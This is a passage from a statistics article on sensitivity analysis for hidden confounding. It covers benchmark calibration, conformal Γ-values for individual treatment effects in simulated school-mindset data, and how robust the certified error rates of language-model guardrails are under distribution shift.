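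The benchmarks are a good reason to doubt the harmful effect, but a hidden variable with the median benchmark might have left it intact. The benchmarks measure only the link with treatment, whereas the bounds assume that the hidden variable also predicts death as well as the model allows. A variable can have a benchmark of 1.63 and still have little to do with survival. Each benchmark is also the largest change among 5,735 patients, and the 35.6 may come from one person with an extreme reading, whereas the worst case at a given Γ changes the odds of nearly everyone by the full factor.

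Benchmarks also depend on how the analyst estimates the odds. Baitairian and colleagues studied 686 German breast cancer patients, some of whom took the drug tamoxifen in addition to chemotherapy. The apparent benefit at five years has a tolerance of 1.35 with the older bounds and 1.47 with their preferred sharp ones. Lee and colleagues, who had analysed the same data earlier, cited an expert who expected any hidden confounding to be weaker than that from tumour size. They put the benchmark for tumour size at 1.17, so the benefit would appear safe. Baitairian and colleagues got 2.05, which makes it appear unsafe. They attribute the difference to cross-fitting, which estimates each patient's odds from other patients' records. Here the choice of estimation method decides whether the result passes. (With chance variation included, the tolerance is only about 1.09, so the result fails against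 either benchmark.)

When several variables are similar, leaving out one at a time can also make recorded confounding look weaker than it is, as McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024) point out in *Calibrated sensitivity models*. The catheter data contain a blood test of kidney function, a history of kidney disease and a kidney diagnosis on admission. If an analyst omits only one of these, the others can partly replace it, and the odds change less than they would without any information about the kidneys. Leaving out all three would capture their joint effect, but the analyst then has to decide which variables to group.

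### Making the comparison part of the model

McClean and colleagues propose to build the benchmark into the sensitivity parameter. If U measures hidden confounding and M measures recorded confounding, their calibrated sensitivity models assume that

$$U \le \Gamma M.$$

Here Γ = 1 means that hidden confounding is at most as strong as recorded confounding, and Γ = 0 means that there is no hidden confounding. In the simplest version, U is the error that hidden confounding causes in the estimated effect, and M is the largest change in the estimate when the analyst leaves out one recorded variable.

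McClean and colleagues try this on 5,000 births in Pennsylvania between 1989 and 1991. After adjustment, babies of mothers who smoked weighed 272 grams less on average, with a 95% interval from 184 to 360. The parents' education was the most influential recorded variable, and leaving it out changed the estimate by 47 grams. The bounds therefore exclude zero until hidden confounding is more than five times as strong as the confounding from parents' education. When they account for chance variation, the interval reaches zero at a Γ of about 3.

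The 47 grams is uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 118. An analyst who treated it as exact would divide 184 by 47 and report a tolerance of 3.9, which overstates how robust the result is. The calibrated model includes this uncertainty in its intervals. McClean and colleagues show that including it can also narrow an interval, depending on how the errors in the two estimates are related. They suggest that calibration could make measures without an everyday meaning, such as average divergences, easier to interpret.

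A calibrated Γ of 3 is easier to understand than an odds ratio, but its meaning depends entirely on M. McClean and colleagues warn that this leaves the parameter "open to potential abuse", because a researcher could choose covariates that make the tolerance look large. In the catheter data, one of their models compares odds on a logarithmic scale, where a tolerance of 1.2 is 0.05 times the benchmark for blood oxygen, 0.37 times the median benchmark and 2.7 times the benchmark for a weakened immune system. A researcher could truthfully write that a hidden confounder would have to be 2.7 times as strong as a weakened immune system, which would make the catheter's harm sound well established.

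McClean and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the variables, because the choice depends on the data and on knowledge of the subject. They ask researchers to justify their choice and to interpret Γ in light of it. A reader who knows intensive care could object that immune status is a poor stand-in for a doctor's unrecorded impression of how sick a patient is. A reader without that knowledge would need to see the full list of benchmarks to notice that the researcher had picked the weakest.

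## A school mindset programme: a tolerance for each individual prediction

The tolerance of 1.2 in the catheter study describes an average over thousands of patients. A treatment that works on average may do nothing for a particular person, so Jin, Ren and Candès calculate a separate tolerance for each one. They combine the marginal sensitivity model with conformal prediction, which uses the past errors of any prediction model to bound its next error.

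Their main example is a school programme that teaches students that people can develop their intelligence. The National Study of Learning Mindsets randomly assigned students in 76 US public high schools to receive the programme or not. Carvalho, Feller and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Treatment Effect Variation in Observational Studies*, used this trial to simulate an observational study of about 10,000 students, in which those with better prospects were more likely to take part. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (2019), which analyses the same simulated data, says the original data were not used, to protect students' privacy.

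The data are simulated, although Jin and colleagues describe them as real. This is an advantage here because we know the right answers. The programme raises a measure of achievement by 0.24 on average, and chance variation between similar students has a standard deviation of 0.5. There is no hidden confounding, so the true Γ is 1.

### Limits from five past errors

Suppose we want to know how well a participant would have done without the programme. We train a model on students who did not take part, to predict scores from recorded traits. Then we test it on five other non-participants, the calibration students, whose actual scores differ from the predictions by −6, −2, 1, 4 and 8 points.

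If a sixth student comes from the same population, that student's difference is equally likely to have any of the six ranks. The chance that it is among the four lowest, and so is at most 4 points, is 4/6, or 67%. If the model predicts 70 for this student, we can say with 67% confidence that the score will be at most 74.

In general, with n calibration students and a target confidence of 1 − α, the limit uses the k-th smallest difference, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Five students can support at most 83% confidence (5/6), and 90% confidence requires at least nine students.

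Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed conformal prediction. This version is called split conformal prediction because it uses separate data to train the model and to calibrate it. The guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of scores, though a poor model makes larger errors and so gives looser limits.

However, the sixth student must come from the same population as the other five, and participants do not. Suppose that students with high expectations of success are twice as common among participants as among non-participants, and other students are half as common. These density ratios, 2 and 0.5, are used as weights. If the calibration students with differences of 4 and 8 have high expectations, the five weights are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 2. A new participant with high expectations also has a weight of 2, so the six weights total 7.5.

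The weighted limit is the smallest difference at which the cumulative weight reaches the required share of the total. At 60% confidence, the unweighted limit was 4 points. With these weights, the first four students account for only 3.5/7.5, or 47%, of the total weight, so the limit rises to 8 points, where the share is 73%.

### Worst-case weights

Hidden confounding makes the weights uncertain. Let p be the distribution of traits and scores among non-participants, and q the distribution of traits and of the scores that participants would have had without the programme. The analyst can estimate the density ratio for the covariate shift, q(x)/p(x), from the recorded traits, and the marginal sensitivity model keeps the ratio for the conditional shift between 1/Γ and Γ. Each student's weight is the product of the two, so it lies between

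$$\ell(x) = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \quad\text{and}\quad u(x) = \Gamma\cdot\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Jin and colleagues' procedure then has five steps:

1. Split the data. Use one part to train the prediction model and to estimate each student's chance of taking part.
2. For each non-participant in the other part, calculate the difference between the actual and predicted score, and sort these differences from lowest to highest.
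3. Calculate ℓ and u for each of these calibration students, and u for the new participant.
4. For each k, give the k lowest differences their smallest weights and everyone else, including the new participant, their largest. The k lowest then make up the share

$$\hat F(k) = \frac{\sum_{i\le k}\ell_i}{\sum_{i\le k}\ell_i + \sum_{i>k}u_i + u_{n+1}}.$$

5. Find the smallest k for which this share reaches 1 − α, and add the k-th difference to the new participant's prediction to get the upper limit.

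Step 4 raises the limit as far as the bounds on the weights allow. In the mindset analysis, the model predicts the 90th percentile of each student's likely score instead of the average, so the limit also adapts to students whose scores are harder to predict.

The bounds on the weights depend on whose outcome is missing. If half of all students take part and Γ is 2, the weights for participants range from 0.5 to 2. For students chosen at random from the whole school, they range only from 0.75 to 1.5, because half of those students are non-participants, whom the calibration data already represent. Prediction is harder for a future student, because neither outcome has been observed. The analyst then needs limits for both outcomes and can set each at 95% confidence to get 90% confidence for the difference, but the resulting interval is wider.

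### What the 90% refers to

If Γ is large enough to cover the true confounding and the participation probabilities are correct, the limit holds for a randomly chosen participant with at least 90% probability. When the analyst must estimate those probabilities, coverage can fall short by an amount that depends on how far, on average, the true density ratio lies outside the estimated bounds. For Γ above 1, the gap between the bounds leaves some room for estimation error. Some approximation is unavoidable. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* proves that when neither the covariate shift nor the distribution of outcomes given traits is known, a method can guarantee coverage in every finite sample only by returning infinitely long intervals most of the time.

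Jin and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data with confounding close to the worst case, at strengths from 1 to 5. Its intervals contained the missing outcome at least as often as guaranteed, while intervals computed without accounting for the confounding contained it too rarely.

Yin and colleagues stress that such coverage is an average over different kinds of people. For example, if the limit held for only 72% of a group that makes up a tenth of the school and for 92% of the other students, the average would still be 90%. No method can guarantee 90% for every kind of student without further assumptions.

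The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples, and an unlucky sample could produce limits that hold for only 85% of participants. Jin and colleagues therefore offer a fixed-sample procedure alongside the marginal procedure described above. For each possible limit t on the difference V between actual and predicted score, it estimates the smallest share of participants who could fall at or below t:

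$$G(t) = \max\left\{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{V\le t\}\big],\; 1-\mathbb{E}\big[u(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{V>t\}\big]\right\}.$$

The first term gives everyone at or below t the lowest permitted weight, and the second gives everyone above t the highest. The analyst subtracts a margin for sampling error and chooses the smallest t at which the result still reaches 90%. In at least 95% of calibration samples, the resulting limit holds for at least 90% of participants.

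In large samples this limit is sharp if we know only that the density ratio lies between ℓ and u, because some distribution within those bounds puts exactly 90% of participants below it. In causal inference we can also observe the mix of recorded traits among participants, so the ratio for the conditional shift must average 1 among students with the same traits. Dorn and Guo's sharp bounds rely on a similar constraint. Jin and colleagues derive the sharper worst case but leave a procedure that uses it to later work.

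Yin and colleagues independently developed a procedure equivalent to the marginal one. They get closer to the sharp limit by requiring the calibration students, once weighted, to match the target population on chosen functions of the recorded traits. They also point out that a loose interval does no harm when the aim is to confirm an effect, because an effect confirmed with a loose interval would also be confirmed with a sharp one.

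The marginal procedure is looser than the fixed-sample one because it rescales the weights to sum to 1 after lowering most of them. If recorded traits do not affect participation, the sample is large and Γ is 2, only 2.7% of calibration students exceed the marginal procedure's limit, compared with 5% for the fixed-sample procedure before its margin for sampling error.

### From limits to a Γ-value

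A participant's score with the programme is known, so the analyst needs an upper limit only for the score the participant would have had without it. If the actual score is above that limit, the analyst concludes that the programme helped. Raising Γ raises the limit. The Γ-value is the smallest Γ at which the interval for the participant's effect includes zero.

In the five-student example, suppose that recorded traits do not affect participation and that we want 60% confidence. The formula in step 4 becomes

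$$\hat F(k) = \frac{k}{k+(6-k)\,\Gamma^2}.$$

For a participant with a predicted score of 70, the limit is 74 up to a Γ of 1.15, then 78 up to a Γ of 1.83. Beyond that there is no finite limit. The Γ-value is 1.15 if this participant scored 75, and 1.83 if they scored 80 or 100.

The ceiling is 1.83 because there are only five calibration students. With 4,650, about the number in the mindset analysis, the same formula at 90% confidence gives a ceiling of about 23. A Γ-value therefore depends partly on the amount of data, as Rosenbaum's tolerance does. Unlike Rosenbaum's, it need not settle on a fixed value as the sample grows, because it also depends on the individual participant's score, which includes chance variation.

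### Γ-values in the mindset data

In the run that Jin and colleagues feature, at 90% confidence, 20% of participants have a Γ-value above 1.05, 7.2% are above 2, and a few reach about 5. They also report averages over ten runs, each with about 2,250 participants. The last column of the table gives rough estimates of the marginal procedure's results if every participant gained exactly 0.24 and chance variation followed a bell curve.

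| Γ | Participants with a detectable benefit, marginal procedure | Fixed-sample procedure | Expected if everyone gained 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.6% | 20.5% | 21% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 9.7% | 7% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 7.0% | 4% |

The choice of procedure matters most for the highest Γ-values. About 2% of participants have a Γ-value above 5 under the marginal procedure. Under the fixed-sample procedure, about 2.5% have one above 10, and some values reach 25. Both procedures use the same data and sensitivity model, but someone who saw only the highest fixed-sample values might think the evidence far stronger than someone who saw only the highest marginal ones.

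The last column is close to the marginal results, so the wide range of Γ-values could arise even if all students benefited equally. In the simulation, a student's chance variation is the same with or without the programme. A participant with a Γ-value of 5 usually has an unusually high score for someone with those recorded traits, and would have scored nearly as high without the programme. The Γ-value measures only how hard the score is to explain without any benefit from the programme, though a parent could easily read it as a sign that the programme helped this child more than others.

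### Choosing the students with the highest values

The guarantee is that, if hidden confounding is no stronger than 2, a randomly chosen participant has at most a 10% chance of both having a Γ-value above 2 and not having benefited. This does not imply that at least 90% of the participants with Γ-values above 2 benefited. They make up only 7.2% of all participants, so the guarantee would hold even if none of them had benefited.

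False claims did make up most of a selected group when Jin and colleagues looked for harm instead of benefit. At Γ = 1, the procedure flagged 3.6% of participants as harmed. But the simulated effect varies mainly between schools and is negative for only a few students in a hundred. Those few are only slightly more likely than others to have a score low enough to suggest harm, so nearly all of the 3.6% must be false alarms. The procedure still met its guarantee, because 3.6% is below the 10% limit.

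Jin and Candès (2023) address this in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among the people selected. They test whether the programme would have helped students who did not take part. Each student's p-value is roughly the weighted share of participants in the calibration data who did worse than the student, relative to their predictions, so a small p-value means that nearly all comparable participants did better.

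The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is the usual way to control the false discovery rate. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of m p-values is at most qk/m, where q is the permitted share of false claims, and selects the k people with the smallest p-values. With 256 students and q at 10%, selecting 20 requires all 20 to have p-values of at most 0.0078, whereas testing one student at 90% confidence requires a p-value of at most 0.1.

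But all the p-values depend on the same calibration students, and weighting can destroy the positive dependence that usually lets Benjamini-Hochberg control the false discovery rate. Jin and Candès therefore set a separate cut-off for each student. To do this, they recalculate the other students' p-values so that they are independent of that student's own p-value once the pooled data are fixed. They prove that this keeps the false discovery rate below q in finite samples. In the mindset data, their recommended versions selected the same students as Benjamini-Hochberg. *Almost Controlled* (2026) has since proved that Benjamini-Hochberg can exceed the permitted rate on such weighted p-values. *A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries with Auxiliary External Data* (2026) proves false discovery rate control for another method of selecting people who benefit, which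 also uses data from outside the study.

Jin and Candès assume no hidden confounding, and they expect that allowing for it may require a substantial extension of their method. Their guarantee for the selected group therefore doesn't include a tolerance for hidden confounding. A Γ-value provides this tolerance for an individual prediction, but without a guarantee for the group.

Even a reliable selection does not show who benefited most. Jin and Candès found the strongest evidence of benefit among students in schools with moderate achievement. But when Carvalho and colleagues simulated the effect, they deliberately included no peak at such schools, at least after accounting for ethnicity and the school's existing beliefs about intelligence. The eight research teams that analysed the data for the original workshop all estimated the average effect at between 0.25 and 0.27, close to the true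 0.24. Yet seven of them reported that the effect depended on whether a school was urban or rural, which played no direct part in the simulated effect.

### Strong confounding of a few students

Jin, Ren and Zhou's objection to limiting every person's confounding also applies to individual predictions, because a single Γ does not distinguish weak confounding of many students from strong confounding of a few. The rare trait in the earlier example multiplies the odds of treatment by 10, and 1.8% of treated and 0.2% of untreated people have it. An interval with 90% coverage that ignored the trait would lose at most 1.6 percentage points of coverage, leaving at least 88.4%. To allow for the trait through Γ, an analyst would have to set Γ to 10. The marginal procedure would then set a limit that only about one calibration student in 900 exceeds, so few participants could score above it.

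Jin, Ren and Candès's theorem partly answers the objection. The loss of coverage depends on the average amount by which the true density ratio lies outside the bounds, so a few strongly confounded students cannot greatly reduce overall coverage. The interval can still be unreliable for those students, and the records don't show who they are. The theorem also doesn't change the reported Γ-value, which still describes the case where every student's weight can be as unfavourable as Γ allows.

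Other sensitivity models replace the limit on each person. Jin, Ren and Zhou limit an average divergence, and *Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* varies the share of people whom hidden confounding affects. In *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, Zhang and Zhao (2022) limit the average squared ratio between the treatment probabilities with and without the hidden variable. They derive sharp formulas for the resulting bounds on average outcomes, and confidence bands that cover the whole curve of bounds as the sensitivity parameter varies. In their data example, the bounds are tighter than under a worst-case limit and easier to compare with recorded variables.

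All three bound average effects, not one person's outcome. Jin, Ren and Candès keep the limit on each individual partly because conformal prediction needs a range for each calibration student's weight, and a limit on an average does not provide one.

### How wide the intervals are

Memmesheimer, Heuveline and Hesser (2025) searched seven databases for *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* and chose 11 papers from 1,250 candidates. They report that the intervals are often too wide for practical use, and that many do not adapt to how hard a person's outcome is to predict. Most of the papers test their methods on simulated data.

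Only two of the 11 methods allow for hidden confounding. One is by Jin, Ren and Candès. The other, by Chen and colleagues, estimates the density ratio from randomised trial data, so the analyst does not have to choose a Γ. However, it requires a trial, which ethical concerns rule out for many treatments.

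## A certified guardrail for a language-model system: turning an error bound into a tolerance

A guardrail is a program that checks the messages going into or out of a language model and allows or blocks each one. Suppose a company tests the guardrail of its customer-service assistant on 1,000 messages picked at random from last month's traffic. Reviewers find 20 wrong decisions, and the company can accept an error rate of at most 5%. The company needs a single tolerance for the error rate, rather than one for each message, as Jin, Ren and Candès calculated for each student. Since every decision is either right or wrong, it can calculate this tolerance with a few lines of algebra.

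Sensitivity analysis of this kind is fairly new to prediction. In 2023, Steingrimsson and colleagues published a sensitivity analysis method for a prediction model's performance in a new population, and they knew of no earlier one. Their method uses an exponential tilt, which for yes-or-no outcomes multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, much as tipping-point analysis does for missing patients. A cap on density ratios, like the one the hospital used for its sepsis classifier, makes the algebra simpler.

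### The worst case for an error rate

Let Γ be that cap, so that every density ratio lies between 1/Γ and Γ. A case is a message together with the outcome of the guardrail's decision. Sahoo and colleagues describe the same set of distributions in terms of selection, where each case's chance of entering the data differs from the average chance by at most a factor of Γ.

Let e be the error rate on the test distribution. Errors can become at most Γ times as common, so the deployment error rate is at most Γe. Correct decisions must keep at least 1/Γ of their share, so the error rate is also at most 1 − (1−e)/Γ. The smaller of the two limits applies:

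$$e_{\max}(\Gamma) = \min\left\{\Gamma e,\; 1-\frac{1-e}{\Gamma}\right\}.$$

This bound is sharp. If Γe is the smaller term, we can give every error the weight Γ and every correct decision the weight (1−Γe)/(1−e), which lies between 1/Γ and 1. The weighted shares then add up to 1, and the error rate is exactly Γe. The other case works the same way, with every correct decision given the weight 1/Γ.

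The second term matters only for poor classifiers, with error rates above 1/(1+Γ). At Γ = 2, for example, the error rate of a classifier that is wrong 40% of the time could rise to 70%, not 80%.

Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, solve a more general version of this problem for randomised trials. They bound how much a treatment effect could change in a new population if, among people with the same recorded traits, the outcome distributions in the trial and the new population differ by a bounded density ratio. They prove that the worst case gives the largest outcomes the weight Γ and the smallest the weight 1/Γ, with at most one value in between. Their algorithm gives everyone the lowest weight, then distributes the remaining weight, starting with the worst outcomes.

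On the company's test data at Γ = 2.5, each of the 1,000 messages starts with a weight of 0.4. That uses up 400 of the total weight of 1,000 and leaves 600. Each of the 20 errors takes another 2.1 to reach the maximum of 2.5, and the correct decisions share the remaining 558. The errors now have a weight of 50 out of 1,000, or 5%, as the formula predicts. (Losses that take many values, such as the cost of each mistake, need a longer formula.)

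The formula also appears in work on privacy. A program is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε. Suppose someone tries to detect such a change from the output, with a false-alarm rate of α. According to *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (2026), the standard limit is that they must miss a real change with a probability of at least

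$$\max\{0,\; 1-e^{\varepsilon}\alpha,\; e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\alpha)\}.$$

Writing Γ for e^ε and the error rate for α, and subtracting the expression from 1, gives the worst-case error rate above.

For a permitted error rate L, the tolerance is the Γ at which the worst case reaches L. Unless L is above 1 − e, the first term decides this, and

$$\Gamma^* = \frac{L}{e}.$$

The company's tolerance is therefore 5%/2%, or 2.5.

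The tolerance is useful even though it takes only simple arithmetic to see that the error rate reaches 5% when errors become 2.5 times as common. E-values were also criticized as trivial, and the answer is similar. Nobody can observe how common errors are in deployment until people have reviewed decisions there, but someone who knows the business may be able to say that no kind of message will become more than twice as common, and that the guardrail will be no more than twice as likely to get one wrong. Together, these limits mean errors can become at most 4 times as common, which is above the tolerance of 2.5. If both factors were at most 1.5, the limit would be 2.25, and the claim would hold.

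As with the second hospital, the claim can still hold when a shift exceeds the tolerance. For example, if messages about refunds become ten times as common and the guardrail makes no errors on them, the error rate falls.

### Two certificates

The 2% is an estimate, based on 20 errors in 1,000 messages. The exact binomial upper bound on the true rate is 2.9%, with 95% confidence. The worst case rises with e, so we can use this bound in the formula in place of the estimate, which lowers the tolerance to 5%/2.9%, or about 1.7. By the nesting argument for the hospital's certificate, a reader can compare this number with any Γ without a further statistical correction.

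Suppose that a second guardrail blocks instructions for making weapons, that the company permits an error rate of only 1%, and that reviewers find no errors in 1,000 messages. If the true error rate were also zero, no finite Γ could produce an error, because zero multiplied by any factor is zero. The tolerance is finite only because we calculate it from the upper confidence bound of 0.30%, and dividing 1% by that bound gives 3.3. A kind of message that the guardrail always misclassifies could make up 0.3% of the test distribution and still have about a 5% chance of not appearing in the sample. If it became 3.3 times as common, it would make up 1% of the traffic.

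| Errors found | Permitted rate | 95% upper bound | Tolerance at the observed rate | Tolerance at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in 1,000 | 5% | 2.9% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 200 in 10,000 | 5% | 2.2% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 0 in 299 | 1% | 1.0% | unlimited | 1.0 |
| 0 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.30% | unlimited | 3.3 |
| 0 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.030% | unlimited | 33 |

The third row uses a figure from Kaur, who calculates that 299 clean prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a harm rate of 1% below 5%. A certificate from a test of exactly that size has no tolerance. It is valid if deployment matches the test, but any shift towards the errors can invalidate it. A tolerance of 2 would require a bound of 0.5% and 598 clean prompts, so doubling the tolerance doubles the number of prompts.

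Kaur lists a large enough sample and a representative one as separate conditions for a safety evaluation. Within this model they are partly interchangeable, because extra prompts can compensate for a somewhat less representative sample. This works only while the guardrail makes no errors. If it makes errors at a steady rate, more data moves the tolerance towards L/e but not past it. This limit is like the design sensitivity in Rosenbaum's analysis.

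*ConformalGuard* (2026) describes a gate for email classifiers that sets a threshold so that the classifier should flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. With a threshold set on emails from the company Enron, one classifier flagged 2.1% of 801 legitimate emails from another collection, SpamAssassin. A classifier built on the language model Claude flagged only 0.6% after the same change of source. A threshold set to use the whole 1% left little margin for an increase like the first classifier's, and the Enron data could not have shown which classifier would exceed the limit.

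*CARE* (2026), which describes a safety layer for AI-written medical summaries, had a larger margin. It applied thresholds chosen on one dataset to another, in 20 combinations, with a 15% limit on how often a summary could violate the rule on omissions. The rate stayed within the limit in 19 combinations and reached 15.5% in the other. *CARE* attributes much of this result to the original rates having been well below 15%, which is equivalent to a tolerance above 1. It still recommends recalibrating for a new domain, partly because the transferred thresholds were inefficient.

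Some guardrails detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its rules. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that developers usually choose a detector's threshold on harmless traffic, and that curated collections of instructions can differ substantially from what real users type. A detector whose threshold was set on such a collection can raise far more false alarms than its designers intended.

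### A feature that could break the certificate

A density ratio of 2.5 may be hard to picture. Rosenbaum's amplification made a single Γ easier to judge by splitting it into an effect on smoking and an effect on the disease. The bounding factor behind the E-value does something similar here. We treat deployment as the exposure, the test as its absence, and an error as the outcome. The risk ratio is then the error rate in deployment divided by the error rate in the test.

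Suppose the two populations of messages differ only in how common some hidden feature is, and the guardrail's error rate on messages with a given value of the feature is the same in both. The feature might be that the writer mixes two languages. If it is s times as common in deployment and multiplies the chance of an error by t, the theorem in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* limits the rise in the error rate to

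$$\frac{e_{\text{deployment}}}{e_{\text{test}}} \le \frac{st}{s+t-1}.$$

If s and t are equal, each must be 2.5 + √(2.5 × 1.5), or about 4.44, to raise the error rate by a factor of 2.5. A feature that is less than 4.44 times as common in deployment and makes errors less than 4.44 times as likely cannot take the error rate from 2% to 5%. A feature that is three times as common would have to make errors ten times as likely to do so. The equal ratios are about 2.85 at the 95% upper bound, where the tolerance is 1.7, and about 6.1 for the guardrail with no errors.

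This directly applies the theorem to a setting that its paper does not discuss. The most similar published method is Smith and VanderWeele's for selection bias, which *Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias* examines. The method uses the same factor to compare people inside a study's sample with people outside it. It concerns the effect of a treatment, so its bounds for the total population need one factor for treated people and another for untreated people. A certificate needs only one factor because it concerns a single error rate.

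Both uses depend on the same kind of assumption. *Strategies to investigate and mitigate collider bias* states it for the selection method: given the treatment and the hidden variable, the outcome does not depend on who was selected. For the guardrail, the assumption is that a message with a given feature is as likely to cause an error next month as it was in the test. This assumption fails if the company changes its rules, because passing a message that was acceptable last month may now be an error. One could count "judged under the new rules" as a hidden feature, but no test message had it, so s would be infinite.

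A feature with the required ratios may raise the error rate by less than in the worst case, as VanderWeele and Ding say of rare confounders. In the worst case, the feature appears in 22.5% of test messages and in every deployment message. If it instead appeared in 10% of test messages and 44.4% of deployment messages, the ratios would be the same, but the error rate would rise only from 2% to 3.8%.

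As in the Swedish cancer records, t can be enormous when many hidden variables act together. Messages differ in language, length, topic and tone. If some rare combination of these is hundreds of times as likely as an ordinary message to make the guardrail err, t is practically unlimited and s only has to exceed 2.5. The result s = t = 4.44 is therefore most useful when the company is worried about one feature it can name, such as an expected rise in messages that mix languages.

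### Guardrails that answer only some requests

Many guardrails act only when their confidence is high and pass the other requests to a person. The certificate then covers only precision, the share of accepted requests that the system gets right. This makes the certificate more fragile, because the pool of accepted requests can also change.

Let a be the share of all test requests that the guardrail accepts and gets wrong, and c the share that it accepts and gets right. The odds of error among accepted requests are a/c. In deployment, a can grow to Γa while c shrinks to c/Γ, so the odds can reach

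$$\frac{\Gamma a}{c/\Gamma} = \Gamma^2\,\frac{a}{c}.$$

When the guardrail accepted everything, errors and correct decisions could not both move this far, because their shares had to add up to 1. Now rejected requests can become more common and make up the difference. They can make up all of it if rejected requests and accepted errors together are at least 1/(1+Γ) of the test distribution, and accepted errors alone are at most 1/(1+Γ).

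Suppose the guardrail rejects 400 of 1,000 test requests and accepts 600, of which it gets 12 (2%) wrong. At Γ = 2, the 12 errors can become 24 and the 588 correct answers can fall to 294. The remaining 682 requests are rejections, 1.7 times as many as before, which is within the cap of 2. The error rate among accepted requests rises to 24/318, or 7.5%. If the guardrail had accepted every request with the same 2% error rate, the worst-case error rate would have been 4%.

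Solving for the tolerance gives

$$\Gamma^* = \sqrt{\frac{L/(1-L)}{e/(1-e)}}$$

when the rejected requests can absorb the change. For a limit of 5% and an observed error rate of 2%, this is 1.6 instead of 2.5. If the guardrail rejected only 50 requests in 1,000, they could absorb very little, and the worst case at Γ = 2 would be 4.2%.

The square arises for the same reason as the one between the marginal sensitivity model and Rosenbaum's. Γ compares each kind of request with all traffic, while the odds compare two kinds of accepted request. A company could avoid the square by stating the cap for accepted requests alone, and then truthfully report 2.5. So a reader needs to know which population the density ratios refer to before comparing two tolerances.

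### The CLINC experiments

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested certificates of this kind on CLINC150, a public collection of short requests to a virtual assistant. The system classifies each request by what the user wants. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the assistant's functions. A gate accepts a classification only if a confidence score is high enough.

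The certificate is an exact binomial bound, like the hospital's. It guarantees a precision of at least 90% on requests drawn from the same distribution as the certification data. The procedure starts at a planned threshold, lowers it step by step, and keeps the last value that passes before the first failure. This lets the gate accept as many requests as possible, but it usually leaves the certified error rate just under the 10% limit, so the tolerance for that limit is barely above 1.

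Out-of-scope requests make up 6.25% of the data that the researchers used for certification and ordinary evaluation, but 18.18% of the official test set. This shift within the collection gives a density ratio of 2.9 for out-of-scope requests and 0.87 for the others, so the official test set is at Γ = 2.9 under a cap on every ratio.

In a controlled test of such shifts, Priye and colleagues varied the share of out-of-scope requests, using five trained models and 30 repetitions for each. When they raised the share to 30%, a gate with the old certificate had a precision of 75.3%, so about a quarter of the accepted requests were wrong. The certificate allowed a tenth.

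When out-of-scope requests make up 30% of the total, they are 4.8 times as common as in the certification data, and other requests are 0.75 times as common. If we knew only that no ratio exceeds 4.8, we would have to allow for the odds of error rising by a factor of 4.8², or 23, which would raise an error rate of 10% to 72%. If we knew that only the share of out-of-scope requests had changed, the factor would be 4.8/0.75, or 6.4, which would raise the error rate to 42%. Knowing the form of the shift nearly halves the worst case here, and a single Γ doesn't include this information. The actual error rate was 24.7%, lower than either worst case. Some errors must have come from ordinary requests, and the error rate before the shift may have been below 10%.

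The researchers then tried to repair the certificate.

| Shift | Repair | Precision | Share of requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | None | 75.3% | |
| 30% out of scope | Reweight with the true ratios | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Reweight with estimated ratios | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident correct answers become wrong | Recertify with new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
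| 10% of confident correct answers become wrong | Recertify with new labels | | 0% |

Reweighting with the true ratios brought precision back above 90%, but the gate then accepted fewer than half of the requests. A company would rarely know the true ratios. With estimated ones, the gate accepted more requests but missed its target, so the new certificate was also unreliable.

The last two rows describe a conditional shift, in which the researchers kept the requests the same but turned a fraction of the confident, correct answers into errors. Reweighting cannot help, because the requests look no different. New labels can help, but when 5% of those answers became errors, the repair roughly halved the share of requests that the gate accepted. At 10%, the gate could not certify any threshold and accepted nothing.

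Monitoring was also slow to detect such a shift. The statistical alarm tested checked two signals at 40 points in time and had labels for 5% of the traffic. When 2.5% of the confident correct answers became wrong, it detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. This is unsurprising, since the shift adds only about one error per 40 labelled requests, and an alarm that checks 40 times needs a strict threshold at each check to avoid going off by chance.

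A shift that raises the error rate only slightly can still require a high cap on density ratios. Suppose the gate was wrong on 1% of some kind of request, and 5% of the correct answers on these requests become wrong. The error rate on them rises by only about five percentage points, to about 6%, but the density ratio for an error on such a request is about 6, higher than for the shift to 30% out of scope. The rare trait that multiplied the odds of treatment by 10 inflated Γ in the same way.

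A company that expects a shift can certify a stricter target in advance. To keep errors below 10% under the official test set's mix of requests, it would have to allow for the odds of error rising by a factor of 3.3, and so certify an error rate of 3.2%. A target takes many more examples to certify if the gate's true error rate is close to it. In an example by Priye and colleagues with 50 groups of requests and a limit of 10%, each group needs 450 accepted examples for an 80% chance of a certificate if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%.

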